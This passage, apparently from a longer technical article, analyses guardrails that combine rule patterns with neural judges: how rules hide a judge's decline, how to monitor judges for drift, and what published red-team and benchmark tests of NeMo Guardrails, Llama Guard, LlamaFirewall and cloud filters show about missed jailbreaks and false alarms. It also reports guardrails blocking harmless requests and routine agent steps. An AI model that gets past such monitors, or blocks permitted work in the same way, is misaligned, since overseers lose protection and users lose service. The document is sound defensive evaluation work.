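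The gap is larger in Yang's AgentTrust, which calls the judge only for actions that the rules classify as ambiguous. The judge's log therefore omits the most clearly dangerous actions and all the actions that the rules allowed, including any harmful ones allowed by mistake.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample.

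*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers but had repayment records only for the loans the officers had approved. The lender couldn't tell whether applicants whom the officers rejected but the AI system would have approved would have repaid. These applicants form an "ambiguous set", so the lender could calculate only upper and lower limits on the system's performance, like the 24% and 94% above.

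A guardrail operator is better off than the lender because the operator can still run the judge on a message after a rule has blocked it, and a person can read the message to decide whether it was an attack. This requires storing blocked messages, and the result applies to the current judge, which may not be the version in use when the message arrived.

#### Checking only what the judge blocks

A second gap arises if people review mainly the messages that the judge blocks. Prostate cancer testing has a similar problem. Men usually have a biopsy only if a blood test gives a high reading, so little is known about cancer in men with low readings, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* explains. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It makes a test appear to catch more of the disease than it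 does, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting heart disease, treats verification bias and selective labels as closely related problems, although the two literatures developed separately.

In the invented example, suppose reviewers check every message the judge blocks and a random 5% of those it allows. Before the decline, they find the 240 caught attacks and about 3 of the 60 missed ones, so recall appears to be 240/243, or 99%. Afterwards, they find 180 caught attacks and about 6 missed ones, which gives an apparent recall of 97%. Apparent recall falls by only 2 points, although true recall has fallen from 80% to 60%.

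Because the 5% is a random sample, the operator can correct the estimate by multiplying the misses found by 20. But 3 misses are too few for a reliable correction. The sample could contain 3 by chance if the true total were anywhere from 12 to 175, so the judge's recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. The medical paper's title warns about the same problem with corrections based on few missed cases.

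### When rules supply the training labels

Rules can also cause the decline. Labelling examples by hand is expensive, so a developer might train or update a judge on the rules' verdicts, which are free. The judge then learns the rules' mistakes along with their correct verdicts.

Spam filters have long done something similar. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up points from many rules and also has a statistical classifier that learns which words are typical of spam. The classifier isn't neural, but it relates to the rules much as the judge does in a guardrail. By default, the rules label its training data. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, the filter learns a message as spam if it scores above 12 points and as legitimate mail if it scores below 0.1.

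A message must get at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body before the classifier learns it as spam, so one faulty rule usually can't create a label alone. The classifier's own verdict doesn't count towards the score, so it can't reinforce itself. Similarly, the mail server Stalwart by default learns a message as spam when at least two public blocklists include its sender.

Even accurate automatic labels leave a gap in a classifier's training data. SpamAssassin's automatic learning uses messages with very high or very low scores, which the filter can already recognise without the classifier, according to a SpamAssassin handbook published by Packt. It excludes the messages in between, where the classifier is most useful. The manual for *sa-learn*, SpamAssassin's training tool, recommends adding examples that people have labelled.

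The labels would be much worse in a guardrail with broad patterns. If 200 of 10,000 messages are attacks, Red Hat's 35 regular expressions would block about 33 attacks and 323 harmless messages. A developer who labelled every blocked message as an attack would mislabel 91% of them. The harmless question about a webcam filter would become an example of an attack, and the retrained judge might start blocking such questions even after someone had removed the faulty rule.

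SpamAssassin can also be set to learn only when the classifier disagrees with the rules, which usually works very well, according to its documentation. In the guardrail, this setting would make the labels even less accurate. Only about 6 of the 326 messages that the regular expressions block and Red Hat's classifier allows would be attacks, so the developer would be training the judge to treat about 320 harmless messages as attacks.

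A judge trained on labels made by the rules also learns to allow what the rules allow. In the invented example, 300 of the 1,000 attacks match no rule, so a developer who labelled every unmatched message harmless would mislabel them. A judge that learned these labels perfectly would score 100% on a test labelled by the same rules, but it would catch none of the 300 attacks, and the stack's recall would fall from 94% to 70%.

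Labels made by rules are sometimes defensible. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from human decisions where experts consistently agree and from observed outcomes elsewhere. A rule for something that is almost never legitimate, such as a command that erases a whole disk, might similarly provide good labels. But agreement among experts is some evidence that they are right, whereas a regular expression's consistency is not, because it returns the same result every time even when it is wrong. Someone has to check a sample of its matches before they are used as labels.

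#### Training a judge on its own verdicts

A judge can also learn from labels it has produced itself. SpamAssassin doesn't support this, because its developers' experiments indicated that it works badly. Piet and colleagues had more success by starting with a month of human labels and then retraining their detector every week on its own verdicts. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%, its miss rate was 0.3%, compared with about 4% for a detector that wasn't retrained. Retraining every week on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own verdicts.

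The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's attacks. The researchers expect the method to fail against a completely new technique. Labels from rules would also fail, since a new technique is unlikely to match the old patterns.

#### Fixes that depend on one another

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google describe a related problem they call a correction cascade. A team has a model for one task and needs to solve a slightly different task, so it trains a second model to correct the first one's output. A third model may then correct the second. Eventually the team can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

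A developer might train a guardrail's judge only on messages that match no rule, then write new rules for whatever the judge misses. If the developer later removes a rule that causes false alarms, the judge starts receiving a kind of message it never trained on. So removing even a faulty rule could increase the guardrail's total errors.

Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. Suppose one team writes a guardrail's rules and another trains the judge on the rules' logs. When the first team broadens a pattern, it also changes the second team's training labels, possibly without either team noticing. Restricting access to the logs, or at least listing who uses them, makes the dependency visible.

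### Running the judge on messages the rules have blocked

Shadow evaluation measures how the judge would have handled messages that never reached it. The rules block messages as usual, and the operator later sends a random sample of the blocked messages to the judge and records its verdicts without acting on them. This adds no delay for users, and the rules can still block a message immediately, without waiting for the judge.

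The sample has to be large enough to separate a real decline from chance. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the judge's recall before and after. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false signal when nothing has changed, the operator needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

attacks in each period. For a fall from 95% to 90%, that is 432, and the usual version of the formula, which pools the two periods, gives 435. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200.

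Calling a strong judge 435 times would cost 68 cents, at the $0.00156 per call that Li (2026) gives in *Who Drifted*. Having a person decide which of the sampled messages really were attacks costs more. If the rules are precise, almost all of them are, and checking 435 at 30 seconds each takes less than four hours. With Red Hat's 35 patterns, when 2% of messages are attacks, only about 9% of blocked messages are attacks, so finding 435 would mean reading about 4,700 messages, which takes 39 hours.

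An operator who can't afford the labelling can still track the share of rule-blocked messages that the judge would also block. If that share falls from 90% to 75% while the rules and the mix of messages stay the same, the judge has probably changed. But the drop doesn't show whether the judge has become worse or has stopped blocking harmless messages that the rules block by mistake.

Shadow evaluation also needs access to stored messages, some of which contain personal data or abusive material. An operator that deletes blocked messages immediately for privacy could run the judge on the sample first and keep only the verdicts, but then nobody could check the labels later.

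A more basic limitation is that the sample contains only attacks that match a rule. It shows whether the judge could replace the rules if they stopped working, but *r* in the masking formula concerns attacks that match no rule. A judge could keep recognising crude attacks while getting worse at subtle ones.

Measuring *r* directly from traffic takes far more work. If 200 of 10,000 messages were attacks, the stack would let through 12 of them before the judge's decline and 24 after it, at the recall rates in the invented example. Those attacks would be mixed in with about 9,800 harmless messages. People would have to read about 19,000 allowed messages from each period to detect the difference.

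### Fixed test sets

Operators can check *r* with less effort by testing the judge on known attacks that match no rule. About 82 of these attacks per period are enough to detect a fall in the judge's recall from 80% to 60%. Testing only the whole stack would take about 356 attacks to detect the resulting fall in its recall from 94% to 88%.

A fixed test set also helps identify what has changed. Li studied systems in which one language model grades another's answers, so a drop in the grades could mean worse answers or a stricter grader. Li had the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if the grader's scores move away from the human ratings, the grader must have changed.

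Checking a judge repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Li tested the common practice of comparing recent scores with the human ratings after every new observation and raising an alarm at the 5% significance level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. An operator who ran one such test a week would still have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests were independent.

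Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets that the grader has changed. If it hasn't, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, however often the operator checks, so a large gain is good evidence of a change. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. It also correctly identified a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. The graders rated quality, not harm, but an operator could run the same test on a guardrail's judge.

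A fixed set of test attacks can't show that real attacks have changed. New attacks belong in a separate set, so that results on the old one remain comparable.

Combining the fixed set with two other measurements helps to locate a change:

| What changed | Judge's results on the fixed set | Judge's recall on rule-blocked attacks | Share of new attacks that match a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Usually change | Usually changes | Stays the same |
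| The attacks | Stay the same | May change | Usually falls |
| The rules | Stay the same | May change | Changes |

The attacks counted in the last column need to come from a source other than the stack's own blocks, such as user reports or incident investigations, because a sample of blocked attacks leaves out those that every part of the stack missed.

### Recording versions and watching for changes

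Logging the model version that the provider reports with each reply takes almost no effort and would have revealed all 50 of Yang's substituted batches. The log should also include the batch size and the format of the messages the judge receives, because Yang's false alarms rose from 6 to 76 with no recorded version change.

Pinning, which means requesting a dated version instead of an alias, prevents many silent changes. But Sculley and colleagues note that a frozen version becomes outdated and that someone has to maintain it and test its replacement. Even a more accurate replacement may perform worse until someone resets its confidence threshold.

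If a provider doesn't report versions, the method of Chauvin and colleagues can alert the operator to a change in the judge. It sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway service returned the probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change made the judge's verdicts better or worse, so the operator would still have to run the fixed test set.

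Operators who run their own judge can also monitor its internal activity. Sandoval and Topcu trained small models, called probes, to estimate from a classifier's internal activity whether each of its verdicts was wrong. Their monitor raises an alarm when the probes flag an unusual number of likely errors, and it requires no new labels. They tested it on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated campaigns, each introducing a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the campaign's attack rate had reached 11.5%. A campaign that stayed much smaller might go unnoticed, and the monitor can't examine messages that a rule has blocked before they reach the classifier.

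### Expiry dates for rules

Rules need monitoring too, because the masking formula also depends on *m*, the share of attacks that match a rule. When *m* falls from 70% to 20%, the stack loses 10 points of recall with the original judge and 20 with the weakened one, so stale rules do more harm when the judge has also declined.

The number of matches doesn't reliably show whether a rule is stale. Automated attackers may keep sending an old attack long after more capable attackers have stopped using it, so the rule continues to match while *m* falls among the attacks that matter. A rule with no matches may be obsolete, or it may cover a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

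When a rule reaches its expiry date, its owner must decide whether to keep it. The owner checks why the rule exists, how many attacks it alone catches and how many harmless messages it alone blocks. Sculley and colleagues recommend similar checks for machine-learning systems, removing one input at a time to find those that no longer contribute. They also advise reviewing old experimental code regularly. As a warning, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly.

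Reviewing AgentTrust's 170 rules at ten minutes each would take about 28 hours. Operators can reduce this work by giving broad patterns short expiry dates and giving narrow patterns, such as a rule against erasing a disk, much longer ones.

Deleting a rule automatically on its expiry date would be risky. It is safer to stop the rule from blocking but keep recording its matches for a few weeks while the judge handles those messages. If the judge misses attacks that the rule would have caught, the owner can restore the rule. For rules against irreversible actions, even this trial could be too dangerous, and the owner should test the judge on stored or invented cases instead.

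A rule may be worth keeping even if the judge already catches everything it blocks, because it still provides protection if the judge later declines. But the rule also hides that decline by blocking the attacks that would reveal it. Deleting the rule would make the judge's errors easier to notice, but only by letting them cause harm. An operator can instead keep the rule and detect the decline by regularly running the judge on a sample of what the rule blocks.

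## What deployed systems and red-team reports show

Few public tests of real guardrail products measure how rules and judges interact. Most cover a single layer or report only the result for the whole stack, and many come from companies that sell guardrails. It therefore matters who ran each test, on what material and with which settings.

### A chatbot check applied to an agent's commands

For the AgentTrust paper, Yang, who developed a competing system, had NeMo Guardrails' self-check rail judge an agent's actions. The rail flagged 96.2% of the harmless actions in the set of 300 scenarios, far more than the same model flagged without it, and 98.4% in the set of 630.

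The rail approved 5 of 133 harmless actions in the first set and 3 of 188 in the second. Its accuracy was 44.7% and 55.1%, only slightly above the 43.0% and 54.6% that a check would score by blocking everything.

The scoring put the rail at a disadvantage because the correct verdict is "warn" in 38 of the 300 scenarios and 98 of the 630. The published totals imply that the rail got none of these right. A check that can only allow or block could have scored at most 87.3% on the first set and 84.4% on the second.

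Yang blames the mismatch between a rail built for chatbots and the task of checking an agent. A command to install a package would be odd in most chats but is routine for a coding agent, and a check that blocks such routine steps makes the agent useless. Other guardrails may have the same weakness. According to Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, developers train most guardrail models to check an agent's inputs and outputs, not the steps in between.

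The test provides little evidence of how NeMo Guardrails performs on chat messages. It also leaves out the execution rails, which NVIDIA provides for tool calls. Yang denies that poor tuning explains the result but tried only one prompt in the rail. The setup instructions also allow any version of the toolkit from 0.10 onwards.

Yang has an interest in the outcome because AgentTrust is also available under a commercial licence. The paper's introduction lists Llama Guard among "static rule-based guardrails", although it is a neural model. Yang also planned to test Llama Guard 3 but couldn't reach its hosting service from mainland China without a proxy. But Yang published the scenarios and the test code, so NVIDIA or anyone else can repeat the comparison with a different prompt or rail.

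### Adding one rail at a time

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test of the toolkit on the kind of task it was built for, a chatbot that answers questions about a company. The main model was Llama 3.1 70B. The test set had 215 interactions, about a tenth of them with several turns. NVIDIA started without guardrails and added them in three steps. The third column below is calculated from the second.

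| Configuration | Policy violations detected | Share of the previously undetected violations that the step removed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 75.0% | – | 0.91 s |
| Content-safety checks on input and output added | 83.0% | 32% | 1.29 s |
| Jailbreak detection added | 89.1% | 36% | 1.36 s |
| Topic control added | 98.9% | 90% | 1.44 s |

Three quarters of the violations were blocked without a guardrail, presumably because the chat model followed its instructions and refused. The guardrails blocked nearly all the rest and made responses about half a second slower. Most of that delay came with the first step, which added two checks.

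Topic control made the largest difference, but this may only mean that the test set contained many off-topic requests. Jailbreak detection would have made a larger difference if the set had contained more jailbreaks. The order in which NVIDIA adds the rails also matters, because a violation that two rails would both catch counts only toward the earlier one. Readers could measure this overlap only if NVIDIA published each rail's verdict on each interaction.

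The article gives no false-alarm rate, so some of the improvement could come from the bot refusing more requests of all kinds. NVIDIA defines a "policy compliance rate" as the share of interactions in which the bot behaves as expected, which could reveal this problem if wrongly refused questions count against it. But the results table lists violations detected, and NVIDIA treats the two measures as the same in the text. None of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of interactions out of 215, so they may be averages over several policies.

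The results support combining judges that check for different things. Because all the added rails are neural, the results don't show what regular expressions would have added.

### Llama Guard's results depend on the test

In a tutorial on adding Llama Guard to its toolkit, NVIDIA promises much better moderation than with the self-check method, but it gives no figures. Meta has published figures for Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA reproduces them in its model catalogue. On Meta's in-house test set, the model caught 69% of harmful English answers, with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

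An outside test found less than half that recall. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, of the AI company Domyn, ran 14 guard models separately on 79,331 texts for *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026). The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 33.3% of the harmful texts. Its published precision implies that it also flagged 11% of the harmless ones, but the paper's confusion matrix for the model implies 27%.

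The two tests used very different material. Meta's figures are for a chatbot's answers, while Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts. Nearly three quarters of their harmful texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that an automatic scorer had rated for toxicity. Llama Guard's recall varied widely by category:

| Category | Harmful texts caught by Llama Guard |
|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 81.5% |
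| Violence | 80.7% |
| Health misinformation | 57.4% |
| Hate speech | 32.8% |
| Sexual content | 29.7% |
| Threats | 20.5% |
| Harassment | 18.6% |
| Profanity | 12.1% |

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of "explicit" harms and 83.0% of "implicit" ones, and they suspect that it matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. The first figure matches the average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second is close to the average for harassment, profanity and threats. But Llama Guard did worst on profanity, which is the easiest of these categories to detect with keywords. The likelier reason is that its standard categories don't include profanity.

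An operator whose policy forbids swearing could add a simple rule layer, such as a word list, which would probably catch much of the profanity that Llama Guard misses. EthicalEye, one of the smallest models in the test at 270 million parameters, shows the opposite pattern, catching 92.3% of the profanity but only 18.6% of the violence.

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss more harmful than a false alarm. The top-ranked model, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, caught 84.0% of the harmful texts, but its precision implies that it also flagged 46% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about 4,500 of the 9,800 harmless messages in NVIDIA's planning example. Flagging every text would have given an F1 of 0.71 on this benchmark, higher than 8 of the 14 models achieved.

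Some of these false alarms are debatable. The researchers counted a text from the toxicity collection as harmful if it scored above 0.5, and about four fifths of the "harmless" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5. With the cut-off at 0.3, Qwen Guard's false-alarm rate falls to about 25%, which is still high.

Another comparison from 2026 gives more weight to false alarms. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran Llama Guard 3 and 4 and various other judges on the same 7,232 prompts for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and several of its models were tested, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. One of the three datasets, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, much like the trigger words in NotInject. Another, ToxicChat, consists of real messages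 to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.

The headline score is the average F1 over the three datasets, and F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are. A judge that catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.86 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, but only 0.65 on ToxicChat, where unsafe prompts are rarer. The separate charts of recall and of safe content allowed are therefore more useful to an operator, who can apply both rates to the share of harmful messages in their own traffic.

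### Llama Guard behind a firewall's rules

*Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, by Radwan and Deschamps, describes how Cloudflare built Llama Guard 3 into a firewall that sits in front of a customer's language model. The firewall sends each prompt to several detectors in parallel, including one for personal data and Llama Guard for unsafe topics. Their findings become fields that customers can use in their own rules, which might log prompts that Llama Guard labels as hateful or block every prompt it labels unsafe.

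The rules here determine how to respond to the judge's findings rather than search the text for harm themselves, and a customer can combine them with other signals, such as a limit on the number of requests. Radwan and Deschamps consider keyword lists useful for precise subjects, but too easy to bypass and too insensitive to context for broader ones.

When the judge is slow, the firewall stops waiting after two seconds and uses the detections that have finished. If Llama Guard's result isn't among them, a rule that blocks unsafe topics presumably has nothing to act on, so the guardrail fails open for that prompt. Customers who would rather block or escalate such prompts need to find out whether their rules can detect a missing result.

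Cloudflare logs the detectors' findings but not the prompts. This protects users' privacy, but it rules out shadow evaluation unless the customer's application keeps its own copy. Radwan and Deschamps mention extensive load tests but give no miss rate or false-alarm rate. At launch, the product checked only prompts, and checks on the model's answers were planned for later.

### LlamaFirewall and its pattern scanner

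Meta combines rules and judges more directly in LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail for AI agents. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, report that Meta uses it in production. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* lists four components:

- PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, looks for jailbreaks and prompt injection in users' messages and in untrusted text such as web pages.
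- AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to read an agent's reasoning and check that the agent is still doing what the user asked.
- CodeShield searches the code an agent writes for insecure patterns, using regular expressions and rules that take the code's syntax into account.
- The custom scanners apply an operator's own regular expressions or short prompts.

Meta tested LlamaFirewall in AgentDojo, an environment for testing attacks on AI agents. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, LlamaFirewall cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. In a comparison of classifiers, PromptGuard 2 alone reduced the share to 3.3%, and ProtectAI's classifier reduced it to 13.7%. On private datasets, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% with a 2.5% false-alarm rate.

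If AlignmentCheck caught 83% of the attacks that PromptGuard 2 missed, the attack success rate would fall from 3.3% to about 0.6%, but the measured rate for the combined system is 1.7%. The gap could arise because the two tend to miss the same attacks. It could also come from differences between the test sets or a different threshold for PromptGuard 2, so it is only weak evidence of overlap.

The summary gives no results for the regular expressions. It shows that the neural components work well together in Meta's tests, but not whether the pattern scanner catches anything they miss.

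The scanner's default patterns can cause false alarms. In Meta's *Prompt Regex Scanner Tutorial*, they block five of six sample messages, including one that only gives the user's email address. A shop's chatbot that used these defaults would block messages from customers who left their contact details, even if the shop had asked for them.

Each block in the tutorial has a score of 1.0, which means only that a pattern matched. The same score from a classifier would mean near certainty that a message is harmful, so an operator who averages or compares scores across the scanners would give an email address more weight than most real attacks.

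In the second half of the tutorial, LlamaFirewall treats input that matches no pattern as safe. With the regex scanner as the only check, it allows a line of code that would execute whatever a user typed, and it records the reason as "default", the same as for an ordinary message.

### Filters on three cloud platforms in early 2025

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*. The tests ended before 10 March 2025, so the results are now of historical interest. The report doesn't name the platforms, and Palo Alto Networks sells its own products for protecting AI systems.

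Unit 42 used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research. It turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, used the same chat model on all platforms, and tested the input and output filters separately. Without a filter, the model refused 109 of the 123 attacks and gave harmful answers to the other 14.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
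| Attacks missed by the input filter | 58 of 123 (47%) | 11 (9%) | 9 (7%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful answers with only the input filter on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |

(Elsewhere, Unit 42 counts 51 misses for Platform 1, which doesn't fit the 65 blocked attacks it also reports.)

Platforms 2 and 3 caught almost the same number of attacks, but Platform 3 blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. Code review requests also caused every false alarm on the other two platforms' input filters. If 200 of 10,000 messages were attacks, Platform 3 would block about 3 more attacks than Platform 2 and about 1,200 more harmless messages. An operator could probably reduce the false alarms by choosing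 a less strict setting, but Unit 42 didn't test any.

The platforms' input filters include classifiers and blocklists that customers can fill. Unit 42 treated each filter as a whole, so the report can't show which part caused a given block or miss.

The joint miss rate on Platform 1 is also unclear. Each filter alone let five harmful answers through, so the two together could have let through anywhere from none, if they missed different prompts, to five, if they missed the same ones. In one count, the output filter caught two harmful answers after the input filter had missed the prompts, which suggests that three got past both. But the same count includes one such catch on Platform 2, where Unit 42 otherwise reports no harmful answers to prompts that the input filter missed.

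The report describes six attacks on Platform 3 as having got past all the defences, but the input filter was off in that test. With it on, no attack produced a harmful answer, so the six should count as misses by one layer rather than failures of the whole stack.

More recent red-team work tends to test a system's safeguards together rather than individually. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards vary greatly in strength between frontier models. These safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. People choosing a model care about its overall score, but a developer repairing a weakness needs to know which safeguard failed.

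### Word lists with the final say

The best-known public failure of a rule placed around a working model came in late November 2024, when ChatGPT users found that the chatbot stopped with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica reported that several other names had the same effect, including "Brian Hood", the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

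According to Ars Technica, the names caused no such problem when developers used OpenAI's models through its API. So the model could write the names, but a filter in ChatGPT blocked them. OpenAI didn't publish how the filter works, but the behaviour fits a hard override that matches exact names. Such a rule may protect one person from false statements, but it also blocks every harmless sentence about anyone with the same name. A judge that could tell the mayor from a namesake would not have helped, because the rule would have overridden its decision.

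China's official guidance continues to pair keyword lists with classifiers. The national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that lists keywords and classification models as ways to check user input. Under that document, providers should maintain about 10,000 or more keywords, and classifiers that cover all 31 risks it lists.

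TC260-003 also sets targets for both kinds of error. A service should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that call for refusal and at most 5% of a set that doesn't. The second target discourages providers from meeting the first with an overly broad word list. However, both targets apply to the service as a whole, so a provider could meet them without knowing whether its keywords or its classifiers were responsible for the results. The standard is recommended, not compulsory.

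### What the reports leave out

Only Yang's paper measures a rule layer and a judge both separately and together, and it does so for Yang's own AgentTrust. The tests of other products don't:

| Tester and product | Tester's interest | What the test covered | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: NeMo Guardrails on agent actions | Sells a competing system | One neural rail | Yes |
| NVIDIA: NeMo Guardrails in a chatbot | Makes the product | A growing stack of neural rails | No |
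| Harsh and colleagues: Llama Guard and 13 others | Work for an AI company | Single judges | Yes, in confusion matrices |
| Artificial Analysis: Llama Guard and others | Partnered with NVIDIA | Single judges | Yes |
| Chennabasappa and colleagues: LlamaFirewall | Work for its maker | Neural components and the combined system | For the neural components |
| Unit 42: three cloud platforms | Belongs to a security vendor | Input and output filters separately | Yes |

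A detection rate is hard to use without results on harmless traffic. Suppose 2% of messages are attacks and a stack catches 98.9% of them, as NVIDIA's did. If its false-alarm rate were 0.6%, like that of Platform 2's input filter, about 77% of blocked messages would be attacks. If it were 13.1%, like Platform 3's, only about 13% would be. NVIDIA's published figures are compatible with either false-alarm rate.

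A guardrail's configuration can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content, which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered the model's recall from 84.0% to 46.8%, its false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%, and its rank from first to tenth. An operator who chose the model from the ranking alone could get very different results by using the other setting.

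Reports include verdicts on individual cases less often than any other information, although publishing them takes testers almost no effort. Yang's test code writes a separate results file for each guardrail and each set of scenarios, so anyone who runs it can compare the files and count the actions that two guardrails both miss. Readers can't get this count from the summary tables in the other reports.
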